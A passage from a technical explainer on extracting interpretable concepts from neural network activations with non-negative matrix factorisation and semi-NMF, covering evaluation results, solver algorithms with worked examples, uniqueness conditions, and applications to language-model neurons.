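| Stability | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
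| Distribution distance | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| OOD score | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

Fel and colleagues define sparsity in the text as the proportion of *non-zero* coefficients, but the numbers in the sparsity row must be the proportion of zeros. K-means uses exactly one of the k concepts per sample, so its non-zero share is 1/k, and its score of 0.95 must be the share of zeros. This implies that k was about 20. For NMF on ResNet50, a score of 0.44 then means that about 11 of the 20 concepts were present in an average image, which is a lot for a person to read. On the other two networks, the number was six or seven.

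PCA, the least constrained method, has the lowest relative error, and k-means, the most constrained, has the highest. NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, so ruling out negative numbers reduces accuracy only slightly at this k. All the errors are still large. If the figures are ratios of lengths, NMF on ResNet50 leaves about a third of the squared length of the activations unexplained (0.57² ≈ 0.32), and even PCA leaves 29%.

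The stability comparison isn't quite fair to PCA, which looks much less stable than NMF. Two directions without negative entries can never be more than 90° apart, so even unrelated NMF concepts are somewhat similar. For example, v₁ and v₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.2, whereas two different PCA directions have 0. The centres that k-means finds within one class are probably even more similar, because each is an average of many similar images. PCA directions also have no fixed sign, and a comparison that overlooked this would treat a flipped direction as a completely different one. A fairer test would report how each method scores when the concepts are paired at random. PCA can still be unstable, because two directions that explain nearly the same amount of variation can rotate into each other when the sample changes slightly.

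The evidence for NMF is mixed on the two measures of realism. PCA has the worst OOD score on every network, as expected if it produces negative values, though the difference on MobileNetV2 is only 0.01. K-means does well on this score because each rebuilt row is the centre of a group of real rows. On distribution distance, NMF does better on EfficientNetV2, PCA does better on ResNet50, and the two tie on MobileNetV2. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes a balance between the other methods, which fairly describes the error and sparsity results. None of the five measures shows whether a person can recognise the concepts.

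### Which concepts people recognise

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 157 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each participant saw concepts from only one method. In each round, they looked at an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five groups of example images, all from the same class, showed that concept. They did five practice rounds and then 15 scored rounds, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The study's clustering method was k-means on single grid positions rather than on ACE's image segments, so all three methods worked from the same kind of table.

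| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001). Its lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3, so Zhang and colleagues claim only that NMF is at least as interpretable as clustering. They also report that clustering beats PCA, which holds for both ResNet50 settings but not for Inception-V3 (p = 0.754). Lower reconstruction error is therefore a stronger reason to choose NMF over k-means than how well people recognise the concepts.

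The display may have put PCA at a disadvantage. It illustrated each concept with the images that scored highest on it, but a PCA direction also has a negative end, which participants never saw. Showing both ends might have helped PCA, but it would have made each concept harder to take in.

Participants didn't notice how badly they were doing. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, those who saw PCA concepts chose correctly 37.8% of the time but reported 78.3% confidence on average, close to the 77.7% reported by those who saw NMF concepts. Ratings of satisfaction and understanding also hardly differed between methods, so asking users whether they find an explanation clear would not have revealed the problem.

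Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each method preserves the network's predictions. They trained dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 species of birds, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the rest of the network. PCA preserved the predictions best and k-means worst. NMF stayed close to PCA, but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the original activations with PCA's or NMF's reconstructions lowered classification accuracy by 2 to 5%. PCA is the better choice if the only goal is to compress a layer, but NMF is better for reading the concepts, because people recognise its concepts much more often and the loss in fidelity is small.

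## Fitting the non-negative factorisation

Given only A, a solver searches for non-negative U and V that make ‖A − UVᵀ‖² as small as possible. No practical method is guaranteed to find the best pair, and sometimes several pairs are equally good.

### Why solvers alternate

If V is known, we can fit each row of A separately by finding the k non-negative coefficients that bring the weighted sum of concepts closest to that row. This problem, called non-negative least squares, is convex, so any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum. Finding V when U is known is just as easy.

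When the dictionary and the coefficients are both unknown, the problem is no longer convex. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. In the small example, v₁ and v₂ fit exactly, and so does the same dictionary with the two concepts (and their coefficients) swapped. Averaging these two solutions makes both concepts (1, 1, 1) and rebuilds sample 4 as (3, 3, 3) instead of (4, 3, 2). The total squared error is then 6, compared with 0 for each original solution.

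Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that even deciding whether an exact factorisation exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of concepts k, but it is only of theoretical interest. According to Gillis's *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), the running time of an improved version grows like (np) to the power k². For 2,000 crops, 2,048 neurons and 25 concepts, this expression has more than 4,000 digits.

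Real activations don't fit exactly, and keeping k small doesn't make the best approximate fit much easier to find. One concept is easy, because PCA's leading direction has no negative entries. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that the problem is already NP-hard with two concepts. (Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness a few weeks earlier.) These are worst-case results, and tables of activations may well be easier than the tables in Vandaele's proof, which encode a graph problem. Even so, a solver can't normally certify that it has found the best fit.

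Solvers therefore hold V fixed and improve U, then hold U fixed and improve V, and repeat. At best, this is guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where no small permitted change lowers the error to first order. That point may not be the best solution.

### Multiplicative updates

The best-known rules for the two steps come from Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. They put samples in columns, so in the notation used here their formulas become:

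U ← U ∘ (AV) / (UVᵀV)

V ← V ∘ (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

The circle and the division work entry by entry. For one sample a, with current reconstruction â, the first rule multiplies coefficient j by (a·vⱼ)/(â·vⱼ), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the real activations overlap with concept vⱼ more than the reconstruction does, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient rises.

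As a starting guess for the small example, take (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) as the concepts and set every coefficient to 1. Every sample is then rebuilt as (3, 2, 3), and the total squared error is 27. For sample 4, the first update is:

- first concept: (4, 3, 2)·(2, 1, 1) = 13 and (3, 2, 3)·(2, 1, 1) = 11, so the new coefficient is 13/11 ≈ 1.18
- second concept: (4, 3, 2)·(1, 1, 2) = 11 and (3, 2, 3)·(1, 1, 2) = 11, so the coefficient stays at 1

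The same calculation gives (0.45, 0.27) for sample 1, (0.27, 0.45) for sample 2 and (0.73, 0.73) for sample 3. The error falls to 6.3. The second rule then updates the dictionary using the new coefficients. For neuron 3 in the first concept, the numerator is 0·0.45 + 2·0.27 + 2·0.73 + 2·1.18 ≈ 4.36. The denominator is the same sum computed with the rebuilt activations of neuron 3, which is 6.12. The entry shrinks from 1 to 0.71, closer to the correct value of 0. Updating every entry this way gives the dictionary (2.23, 1.38, 0.71) and (1.05, 1.38, 1.56), and the error falls to 4.0.

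Lee and Seung proved that neither rule can raise the error. For each step, they construct a convex function that equals the error at the current point and is never below it elsewhere. The update moves to the minimum of this function, where the true error can't be higher than it was before the step. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a step-by-step guide to the proofs.

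The rules are easy to program, but an entry that is zero stays zero, even if raising it would lower the error, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, points out that the updates may therefore not even reach a stationary point, although Lee and Seung wrote that repeating them is guaranteed to reach a local optimum. One remedy is to keep every entry above a tiny positive number. A milder problem is that an entry that should be zero, such as neuron 3 in the first concept, shrinks towards zero but doesn't reach it in a finite number of steps.

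### Coordinate descent and ADMM

Coordinate descent takes one concept at a time and solves for its coefficients exactly while everything else stays fixed. For one sample, the new value of coefficient j is

uⱼ ← max(0, (a·vⱼ − Σ uₗ(vₗ·vⱼ)) / (vⱼ·vⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. From the same starting guess, sample 4's first coefficient becomes (13 − 5)/6 ≈ 1.33, and its second becomes (11 − 1.33·5)/6 ≈ 0.72. The squared error for this sample is now 1.9, compared with 2.5 after the multiplicative update.

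Sample 1 does worse at first. Its first coefficient becomes (5 − 5)/6 = 0, although the sample should contain only the first concept. The second coefficient then drops to 0.5, so the first rises from zero to (5 − 2.5)/6 ≈ 0.42 on the next pass.

Gillis compared the methods on face photographs and on a large collection of documents, giving each one the same ten random starts. Coordinate descent, which he calls HALS, found the best solutions in the time allowed. The multiplicative updates were slow, although each round takes almost the same amount of computation in both methods. Coordinate descent is also the default solver in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The library's user guide, *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, says that the multiplicative updates can minimise measures of distance other than squared error, which is one reason to keep them.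 It also warns that the two solvers may reach different answers for the same table.

CRAFT has its own solver, based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). To update U, it keeps two copies, one that may have negative entries and one that may not, and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the unrestricted copy to fit A while staying close to the other copy. This only requires solving linear equations.
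2. Update the restricted copy by setting negative values to zero.
3. Add the remaining gap between the copies to a running total, which pushes them together in the next round.

The same steps apply to V. Fel and colleagues chose ADMM because it runs well on graphics processors and provides the running totals they need to trace a concept back to the pixels. Scikit-learn's coordinate descent solver doesn't provide these totals. They initialise ADMM with the factors that scikit-learn returns, so someone who only wants the concepts can stop after coordinate descent.

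Changing the objective can require a different solver. FACE adds a term for the model's predictions to the objective, which rules out multiplicative updates, so Bhusal and colleagues use gradient descent and set any negative entries to zero.

### Starting, stopping and scaling

Langville, Meyer and colleagues (2014) note in *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that many NMF algorithms are sensitive to the starting values. The simplest option is to start with random non-negative numbers. The main alternative, NNDSVD, starts with the singular value decomposition and removes the negative numbers. The singular value decomposition gives the same directions as uncentred PCA.

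In the small example, PCA's first direction, (1, 0.82, 0.64), has no negative entries and can stay as it is. The second is (1, −0.17, −1.35), with coefficients 0.64, −1.01, −0.37 and 0.27 for the four samples. NNDSVD splits this into two non-negative candidates:

- the positive entries: direction (1, 0, 0), with coefficients 0.64, 0, 0 and 0.27
- the negative entries with their signs flipped: direction (0, 0.17, 1.35), with coefficients 0, 1.01, 0.37 and 0

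For each candidate, it multiplies the length of the direction by the length of the list of coefficients, then keeps the candidate with the larger product. The products are 0.70 for the first and 1.46 for the second, so it keeps the second. This candidate is a good start because its direction is roughly v₂ = (0, 1, 2), but it gives sample 4 a coefficient of zero for this concept, and the correct value is 1. Coordinate descent can correct this zero but multiplicative updates can't, so the library offers a variant, NNDSVDa, that replaces the zeros with the average of A. According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *NMF*, this variant is the default when k is no larger than either n or p.

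An SVD-based start gives practically the same result every time, which is convenient, but repeating the run doesn't show whether a different start would have led to other concepts. Testing that requires random starts.

By default, scikit-learn stops when progress falls below a tolerance of 0.0001 or after 200 rounds. The fitted model records the number of rounds used, and a count of 200 suggests that the solver reached the limit before converging. Convergence can be judged by the error itself, the change in U and V, or how nearly the conditions for a stationary point hold. Gillis warns that this last measure depends on the scale of U and V. Doubling a concept and halving its coefficients leaves UVᵀ unchanged but changes the slope of the error with respect to each factor, so a solver could appear to have converged because U is small and V is large.

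The scale of the starting reconstruction also matters. In the hand-worked example, coordinate descent set sample 1's first coefficient to zero because the starting reconstruction was too large. In bad cases, it can set a whole concept to zero this way. Gillis recommends first multiplying the reconstruction by the single number that makes it fit A best. Here that number is 0.64, and the scaling cuts the error from 27 to 15.4 before any update.

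After fitting, it is sensible to divide each concept by its length and multiply its coefficients by that length. Otherwise, one concept could seem stronger than another only because the solver returned it as a shorter vector. Both v₁ and v₂ have length √5 ≈ 2.24, so sample 4's coefficients change from 2 and 1 to 4.47 and 2.24. In scikit-learn's notation, W is the U used here and H is Vᵀ.

### Coefficients for a new input

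Once we have learned the dictionary V, we can find a new input's coefficients without another factorisation. We compute its activations a = h(x), hold V fixed, and find the non-negative u that minimises ‖a − Vu‖². This is easier than learning the dictionary, and the answer is unique as long as no concept is a weighted sum of the others. CRAFT does this to get coefficients for whole images from a dictionary learned on crops. The `transform` method in scikit-learn solves the same problem. *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (Vogel, 2023) repeats the update for the coefficients until they stop changing.

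The method returns coefficients even for an input that the dictionary can't reconstruct well. For example, a new input with activations (0, 3, 0) resembles neither v₁ nor v₂, but both involve neuron 2, so the best fit gives each a coefficient of 0.5. The rebuilt activations are (1, 1, 1), and the squared error is two thirds of the input's squared length. Someone who looked only at the coefficients would report a moderate amount of both concepts. The reconstruction error of each new input is worth checking before its coefficients are interpreted.

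### When several dictionaries fit equally well

A perfect solver would still leave one problem. Suppose the table contained only samples 3 and 4, (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2). All of these dictionaries fit it exactly:

| One concept | The other concept | Coefficients for (2, 2, 2) | Coefficients for (4, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 and 0.25 |
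| (4, 3, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Infinitely many other factorisations also have zero error. In the picture of the cone, any wedge that contains both samples and stays inside the positive orthant gives one. A better solver therefore wouldn't help choose between them, and neither would adding a thousand more samples that lie between these two.

Adding samples 1 and 2 does help, because each contains only one concept. With them in the table, v₁ and v₂ are again the only exact answer, though their order and lengths can vary.

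The general version of this condition, called separability, is that every concept has at least one sample containing it and no other concept. Arora and colleagues showed that separable tables can be factorised in polynomial time, even with some noise. One fast method, the successive projection algorithm, scales each row to add up to 1, picks the longest row as a concept, removes that row's direction from all the rows, and repeats. In the small example, it picks samples 1 and 2. If there are no single-concept samples, it returns mixtures of concepts without warning.

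Pure samples make the problem easier, but they don't make ordinary NMF unique. Gillis gives a counterexample with three concepts and four samples, (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first three samples can serve as the concepts, since the fourth is half their sum. But the three individual neurons, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), can also serve as the concepts and fit the samples exactly. Algorithms for separable tables avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the concepts are among the samples.

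In the small example, unlike in Gillis's, each concept also has a private neuron, which no other concept activates. Donoho and Stodden use the same condition for pixels and also call it separability. If the fit is exact and the concepts are linearly independent, having both pure samples and private neurons is enough to make the factorisation unique. The pure samples force the cone of any alternative dictionary to contain the original concepts. The private neurons prevent that cone from being larger than the original, because a concept outside the original cone would need a negative amount of some original concept, which would make that concept's private neuron negative.

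*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes one weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered". For three concepts, each sample's proportions can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure samples. Roughly, the points must spread widely enough to surround the circle that just fits inside the triangle, but none has to be at a corner.

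### Are activations likely to qualify?

Some concepts probably have nearly pure samples. For example, a small crop of a chain-saw photograph might show only vegetation. Pure samples are less likely for a concept such as the saw blade, because a crop of the blade usually includes some background. Gillis similarly argues that separability makes no sense for photographs of faces, because no photograph shows a nose by itself. CRAFT's averaging over positions makes pure samples even rarer, so ICE's single grid positions seem more likely to provide them.

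Private neurons are at least as doubtful, and averaging doesn't help here either, because an averaged activation is zero only if the neuron is inactive at every position. These conditions are hard to check because they concern the true U and V. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that conditions on the data itself would be more useful but are very hard to find.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique and that they have no formal guarantee, but they are reassured by the low variance between their runs. The experiment they cite measures how the class score changes as they remove or add concepts, with five random seeds. Two different dictionaries could produce similar changes in the score, so this is only weak evidence that the concepts are the same across runs.

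### Penalties and repeated runs

They suggest sparsity constraints and regularisation as ways forward. Another proposal, minimum-volume NMF, prefers the tightest cone that still fits the data. These remedies do narrow down the choice, but each does so by adding an assumption, and different assumptions can lead to different answers. For the table with only samples 3 and 4:

- Preferring zeros in V gives (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).
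- Preferring zeros in U gives the two samples themselves, (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2).
- Preferring the tightest cone also gives the two samples.

Only the first recovers the concepts we used to make the data. If the table had included pure samples, the tightest cone would also have been correct.

If a penalty applies only to the coefficients U, the solver can reduce it by shrinking U and lengthening the concepts to compensate. Scikit-learn applies no penalty by default, and when a user sets one, it applies to both factors unless the user specifies otherwise. The default type of penalty only discourages large entries, so producing exact zeros also requires setting `l1_ratio` above zero.

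Repeated runs from random starts can reveal that the solution isn't unique, though they don't make it so. The usual advice is to keep the run with the lowest error, which helps when some runs get stuck in poor solutions but not when several dictionaries fit equally well. In that case, one has to match the concepts from different runs and compare their directions, as in the stability measure. If a concept such as "ski pants" appears in only some of the runs with nearly equal error, it is a poor basis for explaining why the model predicted "shovel".

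## Activations with negative values

NMF suits ReLU layers because their outputs are never negative. Most language models and vision transformers have few or no such layers, so factorising their activations requires changing either the table of activations or the method.

### Where the negative values come from

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of positions, each holding a token of text or a patch of an image. For every position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both read the residual stream and add their results to it. Those results can be positive or negative, so the stream contains numbers of both signs.

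The units usually called neurons are inside the MLP, and their range depends on the model. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 use gated units, which multiply a weighted sum by a gate value that has passed through a function much like GELU. The product can be positive or negative, and of any size. In a Qwen model with gated units, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

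Many vision transformers add a class token, an extra position with no image patch, and classify the image from its final vector. That vector comes from the residual stream, so it also has both positive and negative values, and there is no nearby ReLU where the network could be split instead. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, still applied CRAFT's procedure to vision transformers as well as ResNets, with ten concepts and non-negative coefficients. They found a ResNet50 concept for hands lifting a barbell that they could not predict well from the activations of a small vision transformer.

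### Clipping and splitting

Change one sign in the small example, so that v₁ is still (2, 1, 0) but v₂ is (0, −1, 2). The first concept now raises neuron 2 and the second lowers it. With the same coefficients as before, the table becomes:

| Sample | Coefficients | Activations | Clipped | Split: neuron 1, neuron 2 (+), neuron 2 (−), neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
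| 2 | 0, 1 | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1, 2) |
| 3 | 1, 1 | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| 4 | 2, 1 | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 1, 0, 2) |

Clipping sets every negative entry to zero and then runs ordinary NMF. Sample 2 loses its value for neuron 2, but clipping also affects the fit to samples that had no negative entries. In sample 3, the two concepts cancel at neuron 2, giving 0. With v₂ clipped to (0, 0, 2), v₁ + v₂ would be (2, 1, 2), which doesn't match sample 3, and two concepts no longer fit the table exactly.

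With GELU, clipping changes no single value by more than 0.17, but the loss can add up across many neurons. If 3,000 of them sit at −0.1, they have the same combined length as one activation of about 5.5. With gated units, clipping can remove the values that matter. For example, the neuron that Shone and Dunlap traced in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" through its negative activations, which a clipped table would omit.

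Splitting gives each neuron two columns, max(0, a) and max(0, −a). (The table above leaves out the negative halves of neurons 1 and 3, which are always zero.) Subtracting the second column from the first recovers the activation, but splitting doesn't preserve addition between concepts. The split versions of v₁ and v₂ add up to (2, 1, 1, 2), while sample 3 is (2, 0, 0, 2), so again two concepts don't fit. NMF on a split table can describe a concept that lowers a neuron's activation, but that concept can't cancel another one's contribution. Splitting also doubles the number of columns, and NMF doesn't use the fact that two of them belong to the same neuron. For gated units, even the split merges different cases, since a positive product can come from two positive factors or two negative ones.

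### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF leaves A alone and relaxes the constraint. Only the coefficients must be non-negative:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0

With v₂ = (0, −1, 2) allowed, the example fits exactly with two concepts. Ding, Li and Jordan, who introduced the method, solve it by alternating two updates:

V ← AᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹

U ← U ∘ √( ([AV]₊ + U[VᵀV]₋) / ([AV]₋ + U[VᵀV]₊) )

The update for V uses ordinary least squares to find the best dictionary for the current U in one step. The update for U is multiplicative, like Lee and Seung's, so a coefficient that reaches zero stays there. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the rest to zero, while [X]₋ keeps the negative entries with their signs flipped and sets the rest to zero. This split makes both the numerator and the denominator non-negative, so no coefficient can change sign.

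Start with coefficients (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 1) for the four samples. The first update gives the concepts (3.2, 2.16, −1.12) and (−0.8, −1.84, 2.88), with a squared error of 5.0 out of a total squared size of 39. Their dot product is −9.76. For sample 4, the coefficients then become:

- first concept: √((12.72 + 9.76) / 16.16) ≈ 1.18
- second concept: √((0.72 + 9.76) / 12.32) ≈ 0.92

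After the same update for the other samples, the total error is 2.4.

Neuron 2 already has the right sign in both concepts. But the first concept also lowers neuron 3, and the second lowers neuron 1. Neither true concept lowers either of these neurons. More iterations may not fix this, because the dictionary (2, 1.5, −1) and (−1, −1.5, 2) fits the whole table exactly. It describes sample 1, which contains only v₁, as 4/3 of the first concept plus 2/3 of the second. In ordinary NMF, the cone could not widen beyond the positive orthant. Semi-NMF allows concepts to have negative entries, so pure samples and private neurons no longer make the answer unique.

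The constraint on U excludes very little. Any description of A by k directions with coefficients of either sign, such as PCA's, can be rewritten with non-negative coefficients by adding one direction equal to minus the sum of the others. If a sample's most negative coefficient is −t, adding t to all of its coefficients, including the new one, which starts at zero, makes them all non-negative. The reconstruction doesn't change, because the k + 1 directions sum to zero. Semi-NMF with k + 1 concepts can therefore fit at least as well as uncentred PCA with k.

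The argument that NMF favours parts over wholes is also weaker for semi-NMF, because it relies on concepts only being able to add. A semi-NMF dictionary may contain one direction for a whole dog and another that subtracts the body. Readable concepts therefore have to come from an additional preference, usually for sparsity.

One clear advantage of semi-NMF in the residual stream is that rotating the axes of A rotates the concepts with them and leaves the coefficients and the error unchanged. Clipping and splitting give different results after a rotation, which is a problem wherever the individual axes have no meaning.

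### One word at a time in a captioning model

In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) used semi-NMF on a model that captions photographs. The model consists of a frozen image encoder, a trained connector and the frozen language model OPT-6.7B. They studied eight words separately, including "dog", "bus" and "cake". For each word, they collected the photographs whose predicted caption and human caption both contained it. Each row of A is the residual stream at layer 31 of 32, at the position where the model is about to output the word. This selection leaves out photographs whose predicted caption wrongly mentions a dog, which CRAFT's rule would have kept.

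Their objective penalizes the sum of the coefficients, and they cap the length of each concept vector at 1 so that the solver can't lower the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller. They use 20 concepts per word.

Because these concepts are vectors in the residual stream, Parekh and colleagues could label them in two ways. They looked at the five photographs with the highest coefficients, and they passed each concept vector through the model's output matrix to see which words it makes more likely. The second method doesn't require a person to guess what the photographs have in common. OPT's MLP neurons use ReLU, so plain NMF would have worked on them, but Parekh's team chose the residual stream because it combines the outputs of all earlier layers.

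### Factorising the MLP neurons of language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) ran the most thorough test of semi-NMF on language models so far, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They factorised MLP activations from several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with k set to 100, 200, 300 and 400. Each row of A is one token and each column is one MLP neuron, so each concept is a weighted group of neurons. Multiplying the concept by the MLP's output weights gives the direction the group adds to the residual stream.

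The method adds a sparsity rule to the updates. At every step, it keeps only the largest 1% of each concept's entries by absolute value and sets the others to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons per concept. For GPT-2, which is much smaller, it keeps 5%. The method also scales each concept's coefficients to length 1 and adjusts the concept to match. It adds a small constant to the diagonal of UᵀU to keep the inverse stable. The sparsity rule makes sense for MLP neurons, but it makes the method sensitive to rotation, so it would be hard to justify in the residual stream.

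Initialisation made little difference to the quality of the results. Random starts needed 3,325 iterations on average, starts from the singular value decomposition 2,474 and starts from k-means 1,484. (Anyone reproducing this should follow the paper's appendix, which draws U from numbers between 0 and 1 and V from a normal distribution. The main text swaps the two.)

GPT-4o-mini wrote the small dataset of 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts. If we guess 20 tokens per sentence, that is about 4,000 rows, or ten per learned concept when k is 400.

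The detection score measures whether a concept responds to what its label describes. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the inputs with the highest coefficients for the concept, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. They computed the cosine similarity between the concept and each token's activations, took the highest value in each sentence, and averaged these values separately for the fitting and neutral sentences. The score is the logarithm of the fitting average divided by the neutral average, so it is positive if the concept responds more to the fitting sentences.

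More than 75% of the semi-NMF concepts scored above zero in most of the layers tested. On average, they did about as well as or better than those from public sparse autoencoders (Llama Scope and Gemma Scope), and better than those from autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of concepts.

The other test, steering, measures whether a concept changes what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues prompted the model with "I think that" and sampled continuations while adding or subtracting one concept at each of seven strengths. They took eight samples per setting, or 112 texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The concept's score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting.

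Here semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer and often matched or beat difference of means, a supervised method. That method takes 72 sentences with a concept and 72 without it and subtracts the average activations. The comparison appears only in charts, but the appendix gives semi-NMF's own scores on Llama 3.1 8B for three versions of the sparsity rule:

| Entries kept | Detection, layers 0 / 6 / 12 / 18 / 25 / 31 | Steering, layers 0 / 8 / 16 / 23 / 31 |
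|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99 / 1.67 / 0.81 / 2.35 / 1.89 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.27 / 0.31 / 0.45 / 0.31 |
| 5% | 2.60 / 1.64 / 0.89 / 2.29 / 1.75 / 0.40 | 0.07 / 0.23 / 0.27 / 0.41 / 0.29 |
| 10% | 2.51 / 1.78 / 1.03 / 1.86 / 1.98 / 0.51 | 0.05 / 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.34 / 0.27 |

Shafran and colleagues write that 1% is best on both tests. The table supports this for steering, where 1% scores highest in all five layers. For detection, 10% scores highest in four of the six layers, though the gaps are small compared with the spread between concepts.

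If the logarithm is the natural one, a detection score of 2.99 means a typical ratio of about 20, and 0.48 means a ratio of about 1.6. A weak response can still give a large ratio if the response to neutral text is much weaker. Even with the best of 14 settings chosen for each concept, the steering score in the best layer averages only 0.45 out of a maximum of 2. Semi-NMF steers better than these competitors, but most of its concepts don't steer well.

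The comparison also has some soft spots:

- In later layers, the labels for all methods come from the words a direction promotes, and the test then checks whether amplifying it promotes the labelled concept. That is partly circular.
- The public autoencoders learned from MLP outputs rather than activations, and only 100 randomly chosen concepts from each took part.
- The matched autoencoders had very little data. Shafran's team trained 252 of them and still struggled, since weak sparsity penalties gave dense concepts and strong ones left many concepts unused.
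- A language model did all the rating. On 50 examples its scores did correlate well with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.8).

The paper also doesn't report how much of A its concepts reconstruct, so we can't tell how much of the layer's activity they leave out.

### Groups of neurons that share members

The weekday experiment in the same paper is more convincing than the benchmark scores, because it tests a specific prediction. The seven concepts for Monday to Sunday shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these groups separately in GPT-2 Large and recorded the change in each day's logit, the score the model gives a word before turning scores into probabilities. Amplifying the shared core raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a day's own neurons raised that day's logit, by 0.5 (Tuesday) to 4.5 (Thursday), and lowered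 nearly all the others.

To look for such families more widely, they factorised the dictionary itself with a smaller k, which merges fine concepts into broad ones. CRAFT's recursion instead splits a concept by going back a layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of the words that the fine concepts promoted most were also among the top 50 words promoted by their broad concept, compared with 5% for randomly paired concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%.

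They take this as evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the MLP and isn't an artefact of the method, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The second factorisation rebuilds each fine concept as a sum of broad ones, so a fine concept and its broad concept share neurons by construction, and their effects partly overlap as a result. A random pairing doesn't control for this overlap.

Semi-NMF's behavior with large dictionaries is still unknown. Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 concepts and left dictionaries of thousands to future work, while the largest sparse autoencoders have millions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, lists NMF, PCA and supervised methods as alternatives to sparse autoencoders. A fair comparison would give semi-NMF and the autoencoders the same large dataset and the same large k, and the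 200-sentence comparison falls far short of that.

### Are the neurons already a dictionary?

Splitting by sign gives a simpler option, a semi-NMF that needs no fitting and comes out the same every time. Let the columns of V be the positive and negative directions of every neuron, and let U be the split table. Then A = UVᵀ exactly, with k = 2p and no negative coefficients in U. This is only useful if the individual directions, which Cammarata calls poles, are interpretable and few of them matter at once.

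Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. For comparison, Cammarata cites a 2023 result in which the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and another from that year in which only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the increase can't be attributed to either alone.

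The number of jobs we count for a neuron depends on judgement. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. One rater might call the weaker responses a second job, while another might call them an extension of the first. Cammarata's tool also listed "unrelated" jobs for this neuron, but these often turned out to be predictions that "boat" comes next. Cammarata thinks most such mixtures arise because a neuron's job grows during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

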